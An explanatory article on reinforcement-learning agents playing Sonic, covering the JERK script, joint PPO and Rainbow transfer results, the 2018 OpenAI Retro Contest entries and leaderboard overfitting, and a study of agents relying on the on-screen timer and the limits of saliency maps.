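JERK stands for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge". It has no neural network and ignores the picture entirely, using only the reward. It works as follows:

1. Before each episode, JERK decides at random whether to explore or to replay an old sequence of buttons. The chance of a replay is 0.25 plus the fraction of the million timesteps already used. The first episode is always exploration, because there is nothing to replay.
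2. To explore, it runs right for 100 timesteps, or nearly seven seconds, and jumps at random moments, holding the button for four timesteps each time.
3. If the total reward hasn't increased over those 100 timesteps, it goes left for 70 timesteps while jumping, then tries going right again. It continues like this until the episode ends.
4. It finds the moment when the total reward was highest, cuts the button sequence off there, and stores the sequence with its score.
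5. To replay, it takes the stored sequence with the best average score and presses the same buttons again. If the sequence runs out before the episode ends, Sonic stands still. JERK then includes the new result in the average for that sequence.

Halfway through the test, the chance of a replay is 75 percent, and after 750,000 timesteps JERK only replays. It averages each sequence's scores because sticky frame skip makes a single result unreliable. If a sequence scores 5,000 the first time and 2,000 the second, its average drops to 3,500, and JERK will then replay another sequence that reliably scores 4,000 instead.

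JERK averaged 1,904 and beat PPO. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to its perfect memory and an exploration strategy designed for the game. That strategy raises an old concern that designers build their knowledge of a benchmark into the agent. JERK doesn't have to discover that Sonic should run right, jump now and then, and back up when he gets stuck.

*OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), a contestant's account of entering JERK in the contest, describes where the script fails. On one of the contest's custom levels, Sonic bounced back and forth at a spring for the rest of the episode, probably because JERK's moves were not varied enough to break the loop. The contestant also noticed that Sonic often stood still at the end of a replay. Making him run right instead raised the best score from 4,069 to 4,308. These scores can't be compared with JERK's 1,904 because the contest levels were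 different, but they show how much a designer could gain by adding one rule based on knowledge of Sonic.

### Joint training and fine-tuning

PPO, Rainbow and JERK did not use the 47 training levels. To measure how much training on those levels would help, Nichol and colleagues trained one network on all of them, then used its weights as the starting point on each test level.

*Joint PPO* trained a single network on 188 copies of the game running in parallel, four for each training level. Each copy calculated how to change the network's weights to do better on its own level. The program then averaged these changes and applied the result to the network, so every level had equal influence. Training took hundreds of millions of timesteps to converge, and 100 million timesteps is about 77 days of continuous play.

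They then fine-tuned separate copies of the network on the 11 test levels, for a million timesteps each. Apart from the starting weights, everything was the same as for ordinary PPO, so any difference between the two scores comes from the joint training. They also tried Reptile, an algorithm for finding starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly, but the results were worse.

*Joint Rainbow* needed a different setup because Rainbow learns from stored experience. Nichol and colleagues used 32 graphics processors, each with its own store and eight copies of the game. Each copy switched to a random training level at the start of every episode. The processors repeatedly played a step in each game, added it to their stores, drew 256 stored steps to learn from, and averaged their changes to the shared network. As with joint PPO, fine-tuning started from the resulting weights.

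The table gives the official averages for the test levels and the algorithms' scores at the end of the million timesteps. The ± figures show the spread between three runs of each algorithm and between the four human players.

| Player | Official average | At the end of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7,438 ± 624 | |
| Joint PPO | 3,128 ± 117 | 3,926 ± 78 |
| Joint Rainbow | 2,969 ± 170 | 3,704 ± 151 |
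| Rainbow | 2,749 ± 102 | 3,706 ± 193 |
| JERK | 1,904 ± 22 | 2,307 ± 74 |
| PPO | 1,489 ± 43 | 1,755 ± 65 |

### How much did the training levels help?

Joint training more than doubled PPO's average score, from 1,489 to 3,128. OpenAI wrote in its contest announcement that this showed transfer could have a "large and reliable effect". The evidence is good for PPO, because the comparison is clean, the difference is many times larger than the spread between runs, and joint PPO did better on 10 of the 11 levels.

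The other baselines make transfer look less impressive. Rainbow had never seen a training level, and joint PPO beat it by only about 14 percent. The individual levels give a mixed picture:

| Test level | PPO | Joint PPO | Rainbow | Joint Rainbow | JERK | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel Island Act 2 | 1,491 | 3,283 | 3,576 | 3,771 | 1,305 | 8,758 |
| Casino Night Act 2 | 2,518 | 5,410 | 6,045 | 7,878 | 2,231 | 8,662 |
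| Flying Battery Act 2 | 1,106 | 1,513 | 1,658 | 2,110 | 1,385 | 6,022 |
| Green Hill Act 2 | 2,478 | 8,769 | 6,332 | 6,107 | 3,702 | 8,166 |
| Hill Top Act 2 | 2,408 | 4,290 | 2,848 | 2,378 | 1,902 | 8,601 |
| Hydrocity Act 1 | 623 | 1,250 | 886 | 865 | 2,613 | 7,146 |
| Lava Reef Act 1 | 886 | 2,409 | 2,624 | 2,754 | 267 | 6,706 |
| Metropolis Act 3 | 1,008 | 1,410 | 1,178 | 1,341 | 2,624 | 6,005 |
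| Scrap Brain Act 1 | 1,162 | 1,635 | 879 | 984 | 1,443 | 6,414 |
| Spring Yard Act 1 | 564 | 2,993 | 1,788 | 2,661 | 839 | 6,744 |
| Star Light Act 3 | 2,134 | 1,445 | 2,422 | 1,814 | 2,634 | 8,597 |

Joint PPO beat Rainbow on six levels and lost on five. More than half of its overall lead came from Green Hill Act 2, where joint PPO also scored higher than the humans. On the other ten levels, its average was only 7 percent above Rainbow's.

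JERK had the best score of any algorithm, including joint PPO, on Hydrocity, Metropolis and Star Light. On Hydrocity, Rainbow and joint Rainbow both ended the test at exactly 867 points in every run, less than 10 percent of the way through the level, apparently because they got stuck at the same place each time. JERK, which does not use the screen as input, had reached 3,896 points by the end of the test.

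Rainbow gained much less than PPO from joint training. Its average score rose by 8 percent, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the difference, and it improved on seven levels but got worse on four. Joint training may have helped Rainbow early on, but Rainbow and joint Rainbow had practically the same score by the end of the million timesteps.

Transfer had a large effect on PPO, which learned slowly without it, and a small or uncertain effect on Rainbow. Joint PPO needed hundreds of millions of timesteps of earlier training to score 14 percent higher than an algorithm that had none. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that their best results with transfer were not much better than their best results without it.

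Joint training lowered average scores on Star Light Act 3. The jointly trained PPO network had done well on the zone's other two acts, scoring 6,364 and 8,336 by the end of joint training. But on Act 3, which has the same scenery, it averaged 1,445 during the test, while PPO starting from random weights averaged 2,134. Joint Rainbow also did worse than ordinary Rainbow there. Perhaps the networks had learned habits that suited the layouts of Acts 1 and 2 and had to unlearn them. By the end of the test, joint PPO had caught up, scoring 2,637 against PPO's 2,519.

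### Training levels and zero-shot play

At the end of joint training, the PPO network averaged 5,084 on the 47 training levels. Nichol and colleagues calculated this from the last 10 episodes on each level, so it should be compared with joint PPO's score of 3,926 at the end of the test rather than its official average of 3,128. The training score is about 1,160 points higher than the end-of-test score.

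This number probably understates the overfitting, because the network trained for another million timesteps on each test level before it scored 3,926. Each fine-tuned copy also had only one level to play, while the original network had to play all 47. For Rainbow, these advantages were enough to reverse the gap. The jointly trained network averaged 3,152 on the training levels, but its fine-tuned copies reached 3,704 on the test levels. One set of levels may also have been harder than the other, and there are no human scores on the training levels to check this.

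The training scores also show that overfitting was only part of the problem. Joint PPO scored more than 9,000 on nine training levels, so it was finishing them nearly every time. On another nine it scored less than 2,000, even though it had practiced on them throughout. One of these was Labyrinth Act 2, the level with the long detour, where it scored 1,338. An agent that can't get through a level after that much practice has failed to learn it rather than memorized it, and will probably fail at similar obstacles on new levels for the same reason.

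To see overfitting more clearly, Nichol and colleagues tested the PPO network at intervals during joint training. They plotted its score on the training levels, on the test levels without further learning (zero-shot), and on the test levels after fine-tuning. The zero-shot score hardly rose after the first few million timesteps. The fine-tuned score improved until about 50 million timesteps and then leveled off, while the training score continued to rise.

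"Gotta Learn Fast" suggested that the network started to overfit at around 50 million timesteps. By then it had played each training level for about a million timesteps, roughly as many as the test allows on a new level. With further training, the fine-tuned score stopped rising but did not collapse.

Between the first few million timesteps and the 50 millionth, joint training made the network better at learning new levels, but not noticeably better at playing them before any practice. It may have been learning to pick out enemies and platforms, for example, which would help only after some practice with the new layout. A zero-shot test would not have shown this improvement.

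*Kinetix* (2024) found a similar pattern in simulated physics tasks. An agent trained for 5 billion timesteps on random levels could not solve two difficult walking and hopping tasks without further training. After fine-tuning, it completed them competently, while agents trained from scratch could not complete them consistently. However, on one of the four tasks shown in detail, the pretrained agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch, much as joint PPO did at first on Star Light.

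### Doubts about the benchmark

Nichol and colleagues listed several ways in which their benchmark might be inadequate. One was that an algorithm might solve a Sonic level in far fewer than a million timesteps without any transfer. A high score would then not show that the agent had used its earlier experience. None of their baselines came close to doing this. The best score from an agent that started with random weights was 2,749, while an agent that finishes every time scores at least 9,000.

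"Gotta Learn Fast" also raises the concern that tricks specific to Sonic might beat general methods. JERK is partly such a trick, and it beat PPO but not Rainbow. After the contest, OpenAI said that the winning entries were general machine learning methods rather than hacks, and took this as evidence that people couldn't cheat their way through the benchmark. A related concern was that good ways of exploring Sonic levels might not work in other games. For example, running right and backing up when stuck works very well in Sonic but is nearly useless in a maze.

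Their most serious doubt is that, because mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization, an algorithm that memorizes levels quickly could score well here and poorly on other tasks. The layout never changes during the million timesteps, and an agent that memorizes it gets full credit. JERK's results on Hydrocity, Metropolis and Star Light show that this risk isn't only theoretical. The held-out levels prevent an agent from reusing a sequence it memorized in training, but not from memorizing a new one during the test.

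The small number of levels was another weakness. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* later objected that agents struggled to generalize from so few training levels and that progress was hard to measure. The variation between runs supports the second objection. Rainbow's average on Casino Night Act 2 had an error of ±845, while joint PPO's lead over Rainbow on the whole benchmark was 379. With 11 test levels and three runs, an improvement of a few percent could easily be due to chance.

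*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) kept the split of 47 training levels and 11 test levels but dropped the rule that allowed agents to learn on the test levels for a million timesteps. It divided the test levels into several starting positions and averaged the rewards from those. The paper examined which parts of the picture the agents had come to rely on.

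## The 2018 Retro Contest: entries, winners and how much transfer helped

For the Retro Contest, OpenAI replaced the benchmark's 11 test levels with new Sonic levels that contestants had never seen. The contest ran from April 5 to June 5, 2018. Contestants could practice on all 58 levels of the benchmark and use any other games or data. OpenAI also released recordings of people finishing the levels, which teams could use to start an agent partway through a level or to train it by imitation.

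Of the 923 teams that registered, 229 submitted an agent. OpenAI's servers carried out 4,448 evaluations, or about 20 for each of those teams.

### Submitting an agent

Teams submitted their agents as Docker containers, which package a program with all the software it needs. OpenAI ran the containers on its own machines, so the test levels stayed hidden and every team had the same hardware. Each agent played each test level for a million timesteps and could keep learning as it played, as in the benchmark.

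The contest also limited each agent to 12 hours per level. According to the copy of the rules in *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)*, each agent had six processor cores and one graphics card. Twelve hours for a million timesteps is about 43 milliseconds per timestep. The emulator used about 4 of those, which left about 39 for the agent to choose its action and do all its learning. A larger network might learn more from each timestep but run out of time before the end, and this happened to one of the top three teams.

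### Two sets of hidden levels

During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked teams by their scores on five levels, which OpenAI had made in a level editor and described as low-quality. After each submission, the team saw its score and a video of its agent playing one of the levels. It could then change the agent and resubmit it to see whether the score rose. With 20 attempts, a team could gradually fit its agent to the five levels without training on them.

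OpenAI expected this, so it used different levels for the final. It tested the latest submission from each of the top ten teams on 11 levels made by skilled designers. Each agent played each level three times with different random seeds, which gave 33 runs per team instead of the leaderboard's five. The teams got no feedback from these levels, so they could not adjust their agents to them.

### The final scores

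| Place | Team or baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dharmaraja | 4,692 |
| 2 | mistake | 4,446 |
| 3 | aborg | 4,430 |
| 4 | whatever | 4,274 |
| 5 | Students of Plato | 4,269 |
| | OpenAI's joint PPO | 4,070 |
| | OpenAI's joint Rainbow | 3,843 |
| | OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,498 |

The top score of 4,692 is probably the average over all episodes in the million timesteps, including the early failures, though OpenAI's description of it as performance "after training" suggests a score from the end. The benchmark uses that average, and Dylan Djian, a programming student in Paris who entered the contest, writes in *World Models applied to Sonic* (2018) that the contest results were based on it too.

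The baselines offer another clue. Nichol and colleagues reported both kinds of score for the same three algorithms on the benchmark's own test levels, and the differences between the algorithms depend on which kind is used:

| Comparison | Contest final | Benchmark, average over the run | Benchmark, end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint PPO compared with Rainbow | +16% | +14% | +6% |
| Joint Rainbow compared with Rainbow | +10% | +8% | 0% |

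The contest figures are close to the averages and further from the end-of-run scores. This supports the same conclusion as the rules, but doesn't prove it, because the levels were different.

Dharmaraja's agent averaged 4,692, probably by finishing some levels and getting stuck early on others, as the baselines did. An agent that died 52 percent of the way through the level on every attempt would get the same average.

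These scores can't be compared with those in "Gotta Learn Fast", which used different test levels. Joint PPO averaged 3,128 on the benchmark's test levels and 4,070 in the contest final, so the contest levels were apparently easier for it. Dharmaraja's winning score of 4,692 was 15 percent higher than joint PPO's score in the final. Comparing it with the benchmark's 3,128 would overstate the improvement as 50 percent.

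### How the top three teams did it

**Dharmaraja** was a team of six, including members of Alibaba's search department and Yang Yu, a computer scientist at Nanjing University. They used joint PPO with three main changes:

- The network received color pictures instead of grayscale.
- The agent had more button combinations to choose from.
- The agent earned a bonus for reaching places it had not seen before.

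The program detected new places by reducing each picture to a short code, called a perceptual hash, that stays the same when two pictures look nearly alike. The agent earned the bonus whenever a code appeared for the first time. This gave it a reason to try another route at an obstacle, where it would otherwise get no reward until Sonic got further right.

The new button combinations were jumping left, jumping right and pressing nothing, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI's Retro Contest*, which the website BestHub republished in two condensed versions. In OpenAI's baseline, the agent could run right or jump but couldn't press both buttons in the same timestep.

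According to that account, the team trained its first network, Model A, on all 58 levels for about 1.2 billion frames, until it averaged around 5,500. They then fine-tuned a copy on each level, with extra rewards for collecting coins and finding new places and a penalty for dying early. These 58 copies averaged about 7,000 on their own levels. The team then used DeepMimic, a method for learning by imitation, to improve Model A. The result, Model C, was a single network for all levels and averaged about 7,300.

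The team submitted Model A, even though Model C scored 1,800 points higher on the training levels, because they weren't confident Model C would be stable on unfamiliar ones. They had looked for signs of overfitting by comparing the size of the two networks' weights and the randomness of their actions, but found no difference. Testing on held-out levels would have been a more direct check, but the team had trained on all 58 official levels.

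The numbers for these three models are somewhat uncertain because they come only from the condensed versions, which don't always agree. According to one, Model C beat the best human baseline by about 45 percent. According to the other, it had a win rate of about 45 percent against top humans, which is easier to believe. OpenAI's post confirms the color pictures, extra buttons and exploration bonus, and lists DeepMimic among the ideas that did not work.

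The team **mistake** consisted of Peng Xu and Qiaoling Zhong, two graduate students at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They did not train their agent before the test. They started from OpenAI's Rainbow baseline, added a layer to the network and adjusted two settings.

One setting was the number of rewards that Rainbow counts before it relies on an estimate. Where basic Q-learning counts only the next reward, the *n*-step version counts the next *n*:

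> target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (best estimated value after n steps)

With a larger *n*, it takes fewer updates for a reward to affect the agent's value estimates for the earlier actions that led to it. But the target also includes the results of any bad moves the agent made along the way, so a very large *n* can mislead the agent. OpenAI says only that the team found a better value of *n*.

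The other setting was how often Rainbow updates the copy of the network it uses to calculate these targets. The copy stays fixed between updates to keep learning stable. The team updated it more often so the agent could use new discoveries sooner, which is valuable when it has only a million timesteps.

**aborg** was Alexandre Borghi, a deep learning engineer who worked alone. He also used joint PPO, with a different network and extra training levels from the Sonic games for the Game Boy Advance and the Master System. He noticed that fine-tuning was unstable for the first 150,000 timesteps and sometimes made the agent worse, so he adjusted the learning rate to prevent this. This was sensible because early failures count fully in the average.

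Color pictures were one of Dharmaraja's improvements, but Borghi tried them and found they didn't help. The contest couldn't settle disagreements like this because it compared whole agents, which differed in many ways.

### Did pre-training decide the contest?

Dharmaraja and aborg both trained on other levels first, while mistake was the best agent that started from scratch. Dharmaraja beat mistake by 246 points, or 5.5 percent, and mistake beat aborg by only 16 points.

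Tuning made a larger difference, at least for Rainbow:

| Team | Score | Baseline it built on | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 | Joint PPO, 4,070 | 622 (15%) |
| mistake | 4,446 | Rainbow, 3,498 | 948 (27%) |
| aborg | 4,430 | Joint PPO, 4,070 | 360 (9%) |

The team mistake gained 948 points over the Rainbow baseline by changing the network and some settings. OpenAI gained only 345 points by training the same baseline on other levels first. OpenAI said it was surprised that some of the top submissions were tuned versions of its baselines, and took this as a sign of how much settings matter, especially in algorithms like Rainbow.

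The gap between first and second place may even overstate the value of pre-training. The larger network slowed mistake's agent, which ran out of its 12 hours before completing a million timesteps and so missed the last part of the test, when a learning agent usually plays best. On a faster machine, mistake might have come closer to Dharmaraja or passed it.

But mistake's result doesn't show that transfer is useless. Its agent began the test with much lower scores than the two pre-trained agents and caught up through practice. If the limit had been 100,000 timesteps instead of a million, the pre-trained agents would probably have won easily. The contest partly confirmed Nichol and colleagues' worry that an agent might not need transfer. No agent mastered the levels, but one that started from scratch did about as well as agents that had already practiced for hundreds of millions of timesteps.

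The final also had no PPO agent that started from scratch, so we can't tell from it how much pre-training contributed to Dharmaraja's score. The nearest evidence comes from a contestant who placed fifth on the leaderboard with a PPO agent. Ordinary PPO scored about 3,200 on the leaderboard levels, and joint training raised this to more than 4,000, a substantial gain but smaller than the doubling Nichol and colleagues found.

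Joint training helped on new levels only up to a point. The same contestant trained a network on 47 levels, saved copies of it between 2 million and 200 million timesteps, and then fine-tuned each copy on the 11 levels held out for testing. The training score kept rising to about 5,000, but the fine-tuned scores stopped improving after about 20 million timesteps of joint training. Nichol and colleagues had put this point at about 50 million. By either estimate, most of a run lasting hundreds of millions of timesteps only made the agent better at the levels it was trained on.

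The contestant got a much bigger improvement by fine-tuning a separate copy of the joint network for each of the 27 zones in the training set. An image classifier matched pictures from the test level to the most similar zone and loaded that zone's network. The classifier was more than 99 percent accurate on pictures from the training levels. The leaderboard score rose to 5,525.

If that score is typical, it is the strongest evidence for transfer from any contestant. It also suggests that transfer worked best between levels that looked alike. The classifier always picks one of the known zones, so it would probably assign an unsuitable expert to a level with new scenery. The contestant compared the method to giving the agent extra practice before the test began. That comparison is fair, because each expert had trained for another million timesteps on levels similar to the test levels.

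Pre-training Rainbow was harder. The team mistake got worse results with it, and the fifth-placed contestant's score fell from about 4,000 to about 2,000. That contestant's joint training had lasted only 2 million timesteps across 47 levels, or fewer than ten full-length episodes per level, but the contestant suspected the problem was that a pre-trained agent fills Rainbow's store of experience with similar, mostly successful attempts. Adding random actions helped a good deal, but the score stayed below that of Rainbow without pre-training. OpenAI's joint Rainbow, however, did beat its ordinary Rainbow in the final.

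### A script and a world model

JERK, the baseline script that ignores the screen, did surprisingly well on the leaderboard levels. In *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis*, a contestant who tested more than twenty variants reports a best score of 3,815 for the original script. Doubling the length of each jump helped raise the best score to 4,069. The best variant reached 4,371 and went back to its usual running and jumping after it finished replaying a recorded button sequence.

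JERK's score of 4,371 is about what the fifth-placed contestant reached with ordinary joint PPO. The comparison slightly overstates JERK's performance, because 4,371 was the highest of several runs, but it shows that a script with a few rules about Sonic could score about as well as a neural network trained on 47 levels. The leaders scored about 6,000.

Djian tried something more ambitious, a world model, and won one of OpenAI's three prizes for the best write-up. The agent had three parts, which he trained separately:

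1. One network compressed each picture into 200 numbers and learned to reconstruct the picture from them.
2. A second network learned to predict the next set of numbers from the current set and the agent's action. Its memory gave the agent some information about where Sonic was heading.
3. A small controller, with about 9,000 weights, chose the buttons.

The program trained the controller by a form of evolution. In each generation, it created 80 controllers with slightly different weights, ran each for five episodes, and gave the next generation weights close to those of the best performers.

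The submitted agent scored about 1,800. One problem was that Djian had time for only about 80 generations before the deadline, while the method's original experiment on a simple driving game had used more than 1,000. He had also trained the predictor on human recordings at 60 frames per second, while the contest gave the agent 15. In his tests, the same agents averaged 2,004 at 60 frames per second and 1,830 at 15. To save computing time, he had also stopped episodes in which Sonic went too long without progress, which discouraged the agent from going back to find another route.

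Another contestant combined a world model with PPO and a reward for curiosity, and scored 2,337, around 149th place. The curiosity reward was supposed to make the agent explore, but the agent tended to stand still until the world model had nothing more to learn from the view, then walk a little further and stop again. The contestant concluded that an agent could get the same score by holding right and jumping now and then. Neither project had much time or hardware, so their results are weak evidence about world models in general. They do help explain why tuned baselines dominated the contest, since the baselines worked from the first day and contestants had two months to get a new method working.

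### Overfitting to the leaderboard

The top leaderboard scores were around 6,000, and one contestant put the highest at about 6,400. The winning score in the final was 4,692. The drop of 1,300 points or more looks like overfitting, but harder levels or luck on the leaderboard may explain some of it.

Harder levels alone probably don't explain the drop in scores. OpenAI's untuned Rainbow scored about 4,000 on the leaderboard levels, according to the fifth-placed contestant, and 3,498 in the final. Students of Plato, who reached second place on the leaderboard by tuning Rainbow, scored about 6,000 there and 4,269 in the final. Their lead over untuned Rainbow shrank from roughly 2,000 points to 771. If the final levels had just been harder for everyone, the lead should not have shrunk this much. The tuning helped on new levels, but apparently less than half as much as on the levels where the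 team could see its score.

This is overfitting by the designer, the kind that most concerned Whiteson and colleagues in 2011. The network built by the team Students of Plato started each test from random weights, so the team could carry information about the leaderboard levels from one attempt to the next only through its choice of settings.

JERK provides a small example. On the one level that contestants could watch, Sonic kept getting stuck at a spring, so the contestant added a spin attack to the script to get him past it. It worked on that level, but the overall score went down. Later changes to stop Sonic from pushing against walls were also based on watching that level, and they didn't raise the overall score either. The contestant suspected that they had hurt the agent on the other four levels.

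Scores also depended on luck. The fifth-placed contestant submitted identical agents several times and found that their scores could vary by as much as 1,000 points in either direction. An agent that happens to find a way around an obstacle early can practice the rest of the level for hours, while one that doesn't may settle into a bad habit. The JERK contestant also ran Rainbow twice on the same level and saw both outcomes. In one run, Sonic passed the first three obstacles smoothly, but in the other he got through them at first, then turned back and spent the rest of the video pacing in front of two spiked balls.

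With scores this variable, a team's best result will usually be higher than its agent's true average. Suppose an agent's true average is 5,000 and its scores have a standard deviation of 500. The best of 20 submissions will then average around 5,900, even if the team never changes the agent. On a new test, the agent would score about 5,000 on average. If the leaderboard scores that people remembered were each team's best, luck could account for much of the drop.

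The final was more reliable because it averaged 33 runs instead of five. If all runs were independent and equally variable, a swing of 1,000 points on the leaderboard would shrink to about 390 in the final:

> 1,000 × √(5 ÷ 33) ≈ 390

That is still large compared with the differences between the teams. Second and third place, 16 points apart, were effectively tied. Judged on the final alone, Dharmaraja's 246-point lead could also be chance, but the team had also led the leaderboard, which used different levels.

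According to OpenAI, the order of the top teams changed little between the leaderboard and the final. The leaderboard ranking was therefore still useful, even though overfitting and luck had inflated the scores. The top five teams all beat every baseline in the final, so at least some of their improvements worked on levels they had never tried.

### What OpenAI concluded, and the second contest

OpenAI took the results as support for its benchmark, because no team had won with tricks specific to Sonic. The scores were also far below the maximum of 10,000, which left plenty of room for better methods.

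The results do support the narrower claim that in two months no one found a simple trick that beat a well-tuned learning algorithm. JERK was such a trick, and it came close to joint PPO on the leaderboard. Dharmaraja's exploration bonus is a general idea, but its extra buttons were based on knowledge of how people play Sonic. Such knowledge helps on any Sonic level, so testing on new Sonic levels can't show whether an agent depends on it.

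The contest was less successful as a search for new ways to transfer skills. OpenAI acknowledged that the best approaches were not radically different from those it had already found to work. Two of the top three teams improved its joint PPO and the other improved its Rainbow. A team with limited time could expect to score higher by adjusting Rainbow's settings than by inventing a transfer method. The fifth-placed contestant realized this after the contest ended, when they learned that changing two settings in the Rainbow baseline was enough to score about 6,000 points on the leaderboard. The zone experts had taken much more work and scored 5,525.

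OpenAI planned to start a second contest within a few months and hoped that more unusual methods would succeed in it. It had numbered the first one 2018-1, but there is no sign that a 2018-2 ever took place. In 2020 it worked with the competition platform AIcrowd on a different contest, which Amazon Web Services sponsored. That contest used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically, instead of a small number of handmade levels.

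## The Sonic agent that learned from the on-screen timer

The Retro Contest ranked agents by score, which did not show what on the screen they had learned to respond to. Xingyou Song and colleagues at Google and MIT examined this question in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (December 2019). They trained agents on the Sonic benchmark's training levels until the average reward reached about 5,000, then tested them on the held-out levels without further training.

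In Sonic, a scoreboard in the top left corner of the screen shows the score, the time and the number of rings collected. When Song and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture most affected their agent, the timer stood out, along with clouds and background textures. They also trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, not Sonic, the ground or any enemies, and it still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels.

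They call this kind of problem *observational overfitting*. The agent learns to rely on parts of its observation that have nothing to do with how the game works but happen to correlate with progress in the training levels.

### How a timer can guide an agent

Suppose a training level has a pit that Sonic usually reaches after 12 seconds. An agent could learn to jump it by the clock as follows:

1. The agent happens to jump at the pit and survives. The training algorithm makes jumping more likely when the screen looks like that. The screen shows both a pit and the digits 0:12, so the network's response to both may grow stronger.
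2. On the next attempt, the layout is the same. If the agent plays the opening in the same way, Sonic reaches the pit at about 0:12 again, and a jump triggered by the digits works as well as one triggered by the pit.
3. As the agent's play becomes more consistent, the time predicts Sonic's position more accurately, so the digits become an even better guide.
4. On a new level, Sonic may be on flat ground at 0:12, or may have fallen into a pit at 0:09. The digits now trigger the jump at the wrong time.

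An agent like this resembles the Brute and JERK, which replay lists of button presses. The timer marks its place in the list.

The network can't identify which of the 47 levels it is playing from the clock alone, because the clock starts at zero on every level. The score and ring counters may have helped the network identify the level, because they change at different moments on different levels. Some moves, such as running right and jumping now and then, also work on most levels.

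Background scenery can serve the same purpose as the timer. It scrolls backward as Sonic moves forward, so the position of a particular cloud shows how far he has come.

### Saliency maps and the hint-pixel test

The picture that drew attention to the timer was a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Song and colleagues used a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. A program blurs a small patch of the picture, gives the altered picture to the network, and measures how much the output changes. A policy network produces a number for each action, and a higher number makes the action more likely. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes:

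> saliency = ½ × Σ (number for each action with the original picture − number with the blurred picture)²

Suppose the network outputs 2.0 for jumping and 1.0 for running right. If blurring a pit changes these to 0.5 and 1.5, the pit's saliency is ½ × (1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.25. If blurring a cloud changes only the first number, to 1.9, the cloud's saliency is 0.005. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction and colors the picture by saliency. It can make a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward.

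Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents they had deliberately overfitted. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. These pixels encoded the move a strong agent would most likely make. They then trained new agents to predict the strong agent's moves. They trained a control group the same way, but with random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

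All the agents scored at or above the human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the overfitted agents responded strongly to the hint pixels.

The saliency maps also helped people without expert knowledge. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing *Breakout*, and asked which had the more robust strategy. At first, 35 percent chose the control agent, but 58 percent did after seeing the same videos with the maps.

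This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where to look. With an ordinary agent, an observer has to work out what a bright patch on the map means. In *Pong*, for instance, the maps showed an agent responding mainly to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had memorized a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent, which is plausible, but the maps alone don't prove it.

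### Do saliency maps explain behavior?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argued in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers were reading too much into saliency maps. They found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaved using saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested several such claims by changing the game. One popular claim was that *Breakout* agents learn to aim the ball through a gap in the bricks, since saliency maps often highlight the gap. If so, the highlighting should follow the gap when it moves. But when they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the saliency around the gap changed, which suggested that the saliency depended at least partly on the gap's location.

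Another of their tests closely resembles the Sonic case. In *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died sooner, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern as before. The agent depended on the score display, but the saliency map did not show how much each change would reduce its reward.

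In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) later found a weakness in Greydanus and colleagues' method, which Song and colleagues had used. They replaced the weights in a network's layers with random ones, starting with the final layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice of action. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a great deal, but maps made with this method changed relatively little when the final layer was random. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up the changes for all actions. Counting only the chosen action made the maps much more sensitive to the network's weights.

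They also found that most methods regularly highlighted the score display, a good indicator of a situation's value. This highlighting may therefore reflect the agent's estimate of future reward more than its choice of buttons. The timer in the Sonic map is red, the color Greydanus and colleagues used for the reward estimate. If Song and colleagues kept that convention, their map is only indirect evidence that the timer affected the agent's actions.

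Saliency maps are still useful for deciding what to test. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict an Atari game's reward from the screen. For *Seaquest*, the map highlighted the score display, and hiding the score made the predictions much noisier. For *Breakout*, it highlighted the ball, and hiding the score made no difference. The maps had highlighted the right part of the screen in both games, but the researchers had to hide the score to confirm this.

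Newer methods may produce more reliable maps. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) reports that its method, VisionMask, reflected agents' decisions more faithfully than five alternatives in six environments. But *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as mainly an exploratory tool in this field.

### Hiding the scoreboard

Song and colleagues also had more direct evidence. They trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard and compared their average test rewards with those of agents that could see it. They used two network designs, NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA:

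| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard hidden | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8%) |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (11%) |

The standard deviation between runs was 40, and the increases were about two and three times that. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. With three runs for each average, the standard error of the difference would be about 33, and chance would be an unlikely explanation, especially since both networks improved.

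This is stronger evidence than the saliency map because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result on new levels. Hiding the scoreboard improved the agent's play, although removing information would normally make an agent play worse, or at best no better. This suggests that the visible scoreboard had led the networks to learn something that didn't carry over to new levels. The scoreboard-only agent shows only that the scoreboard provides enough information to do well on the training levels. An agent that sees the whole screen might still ignore it.

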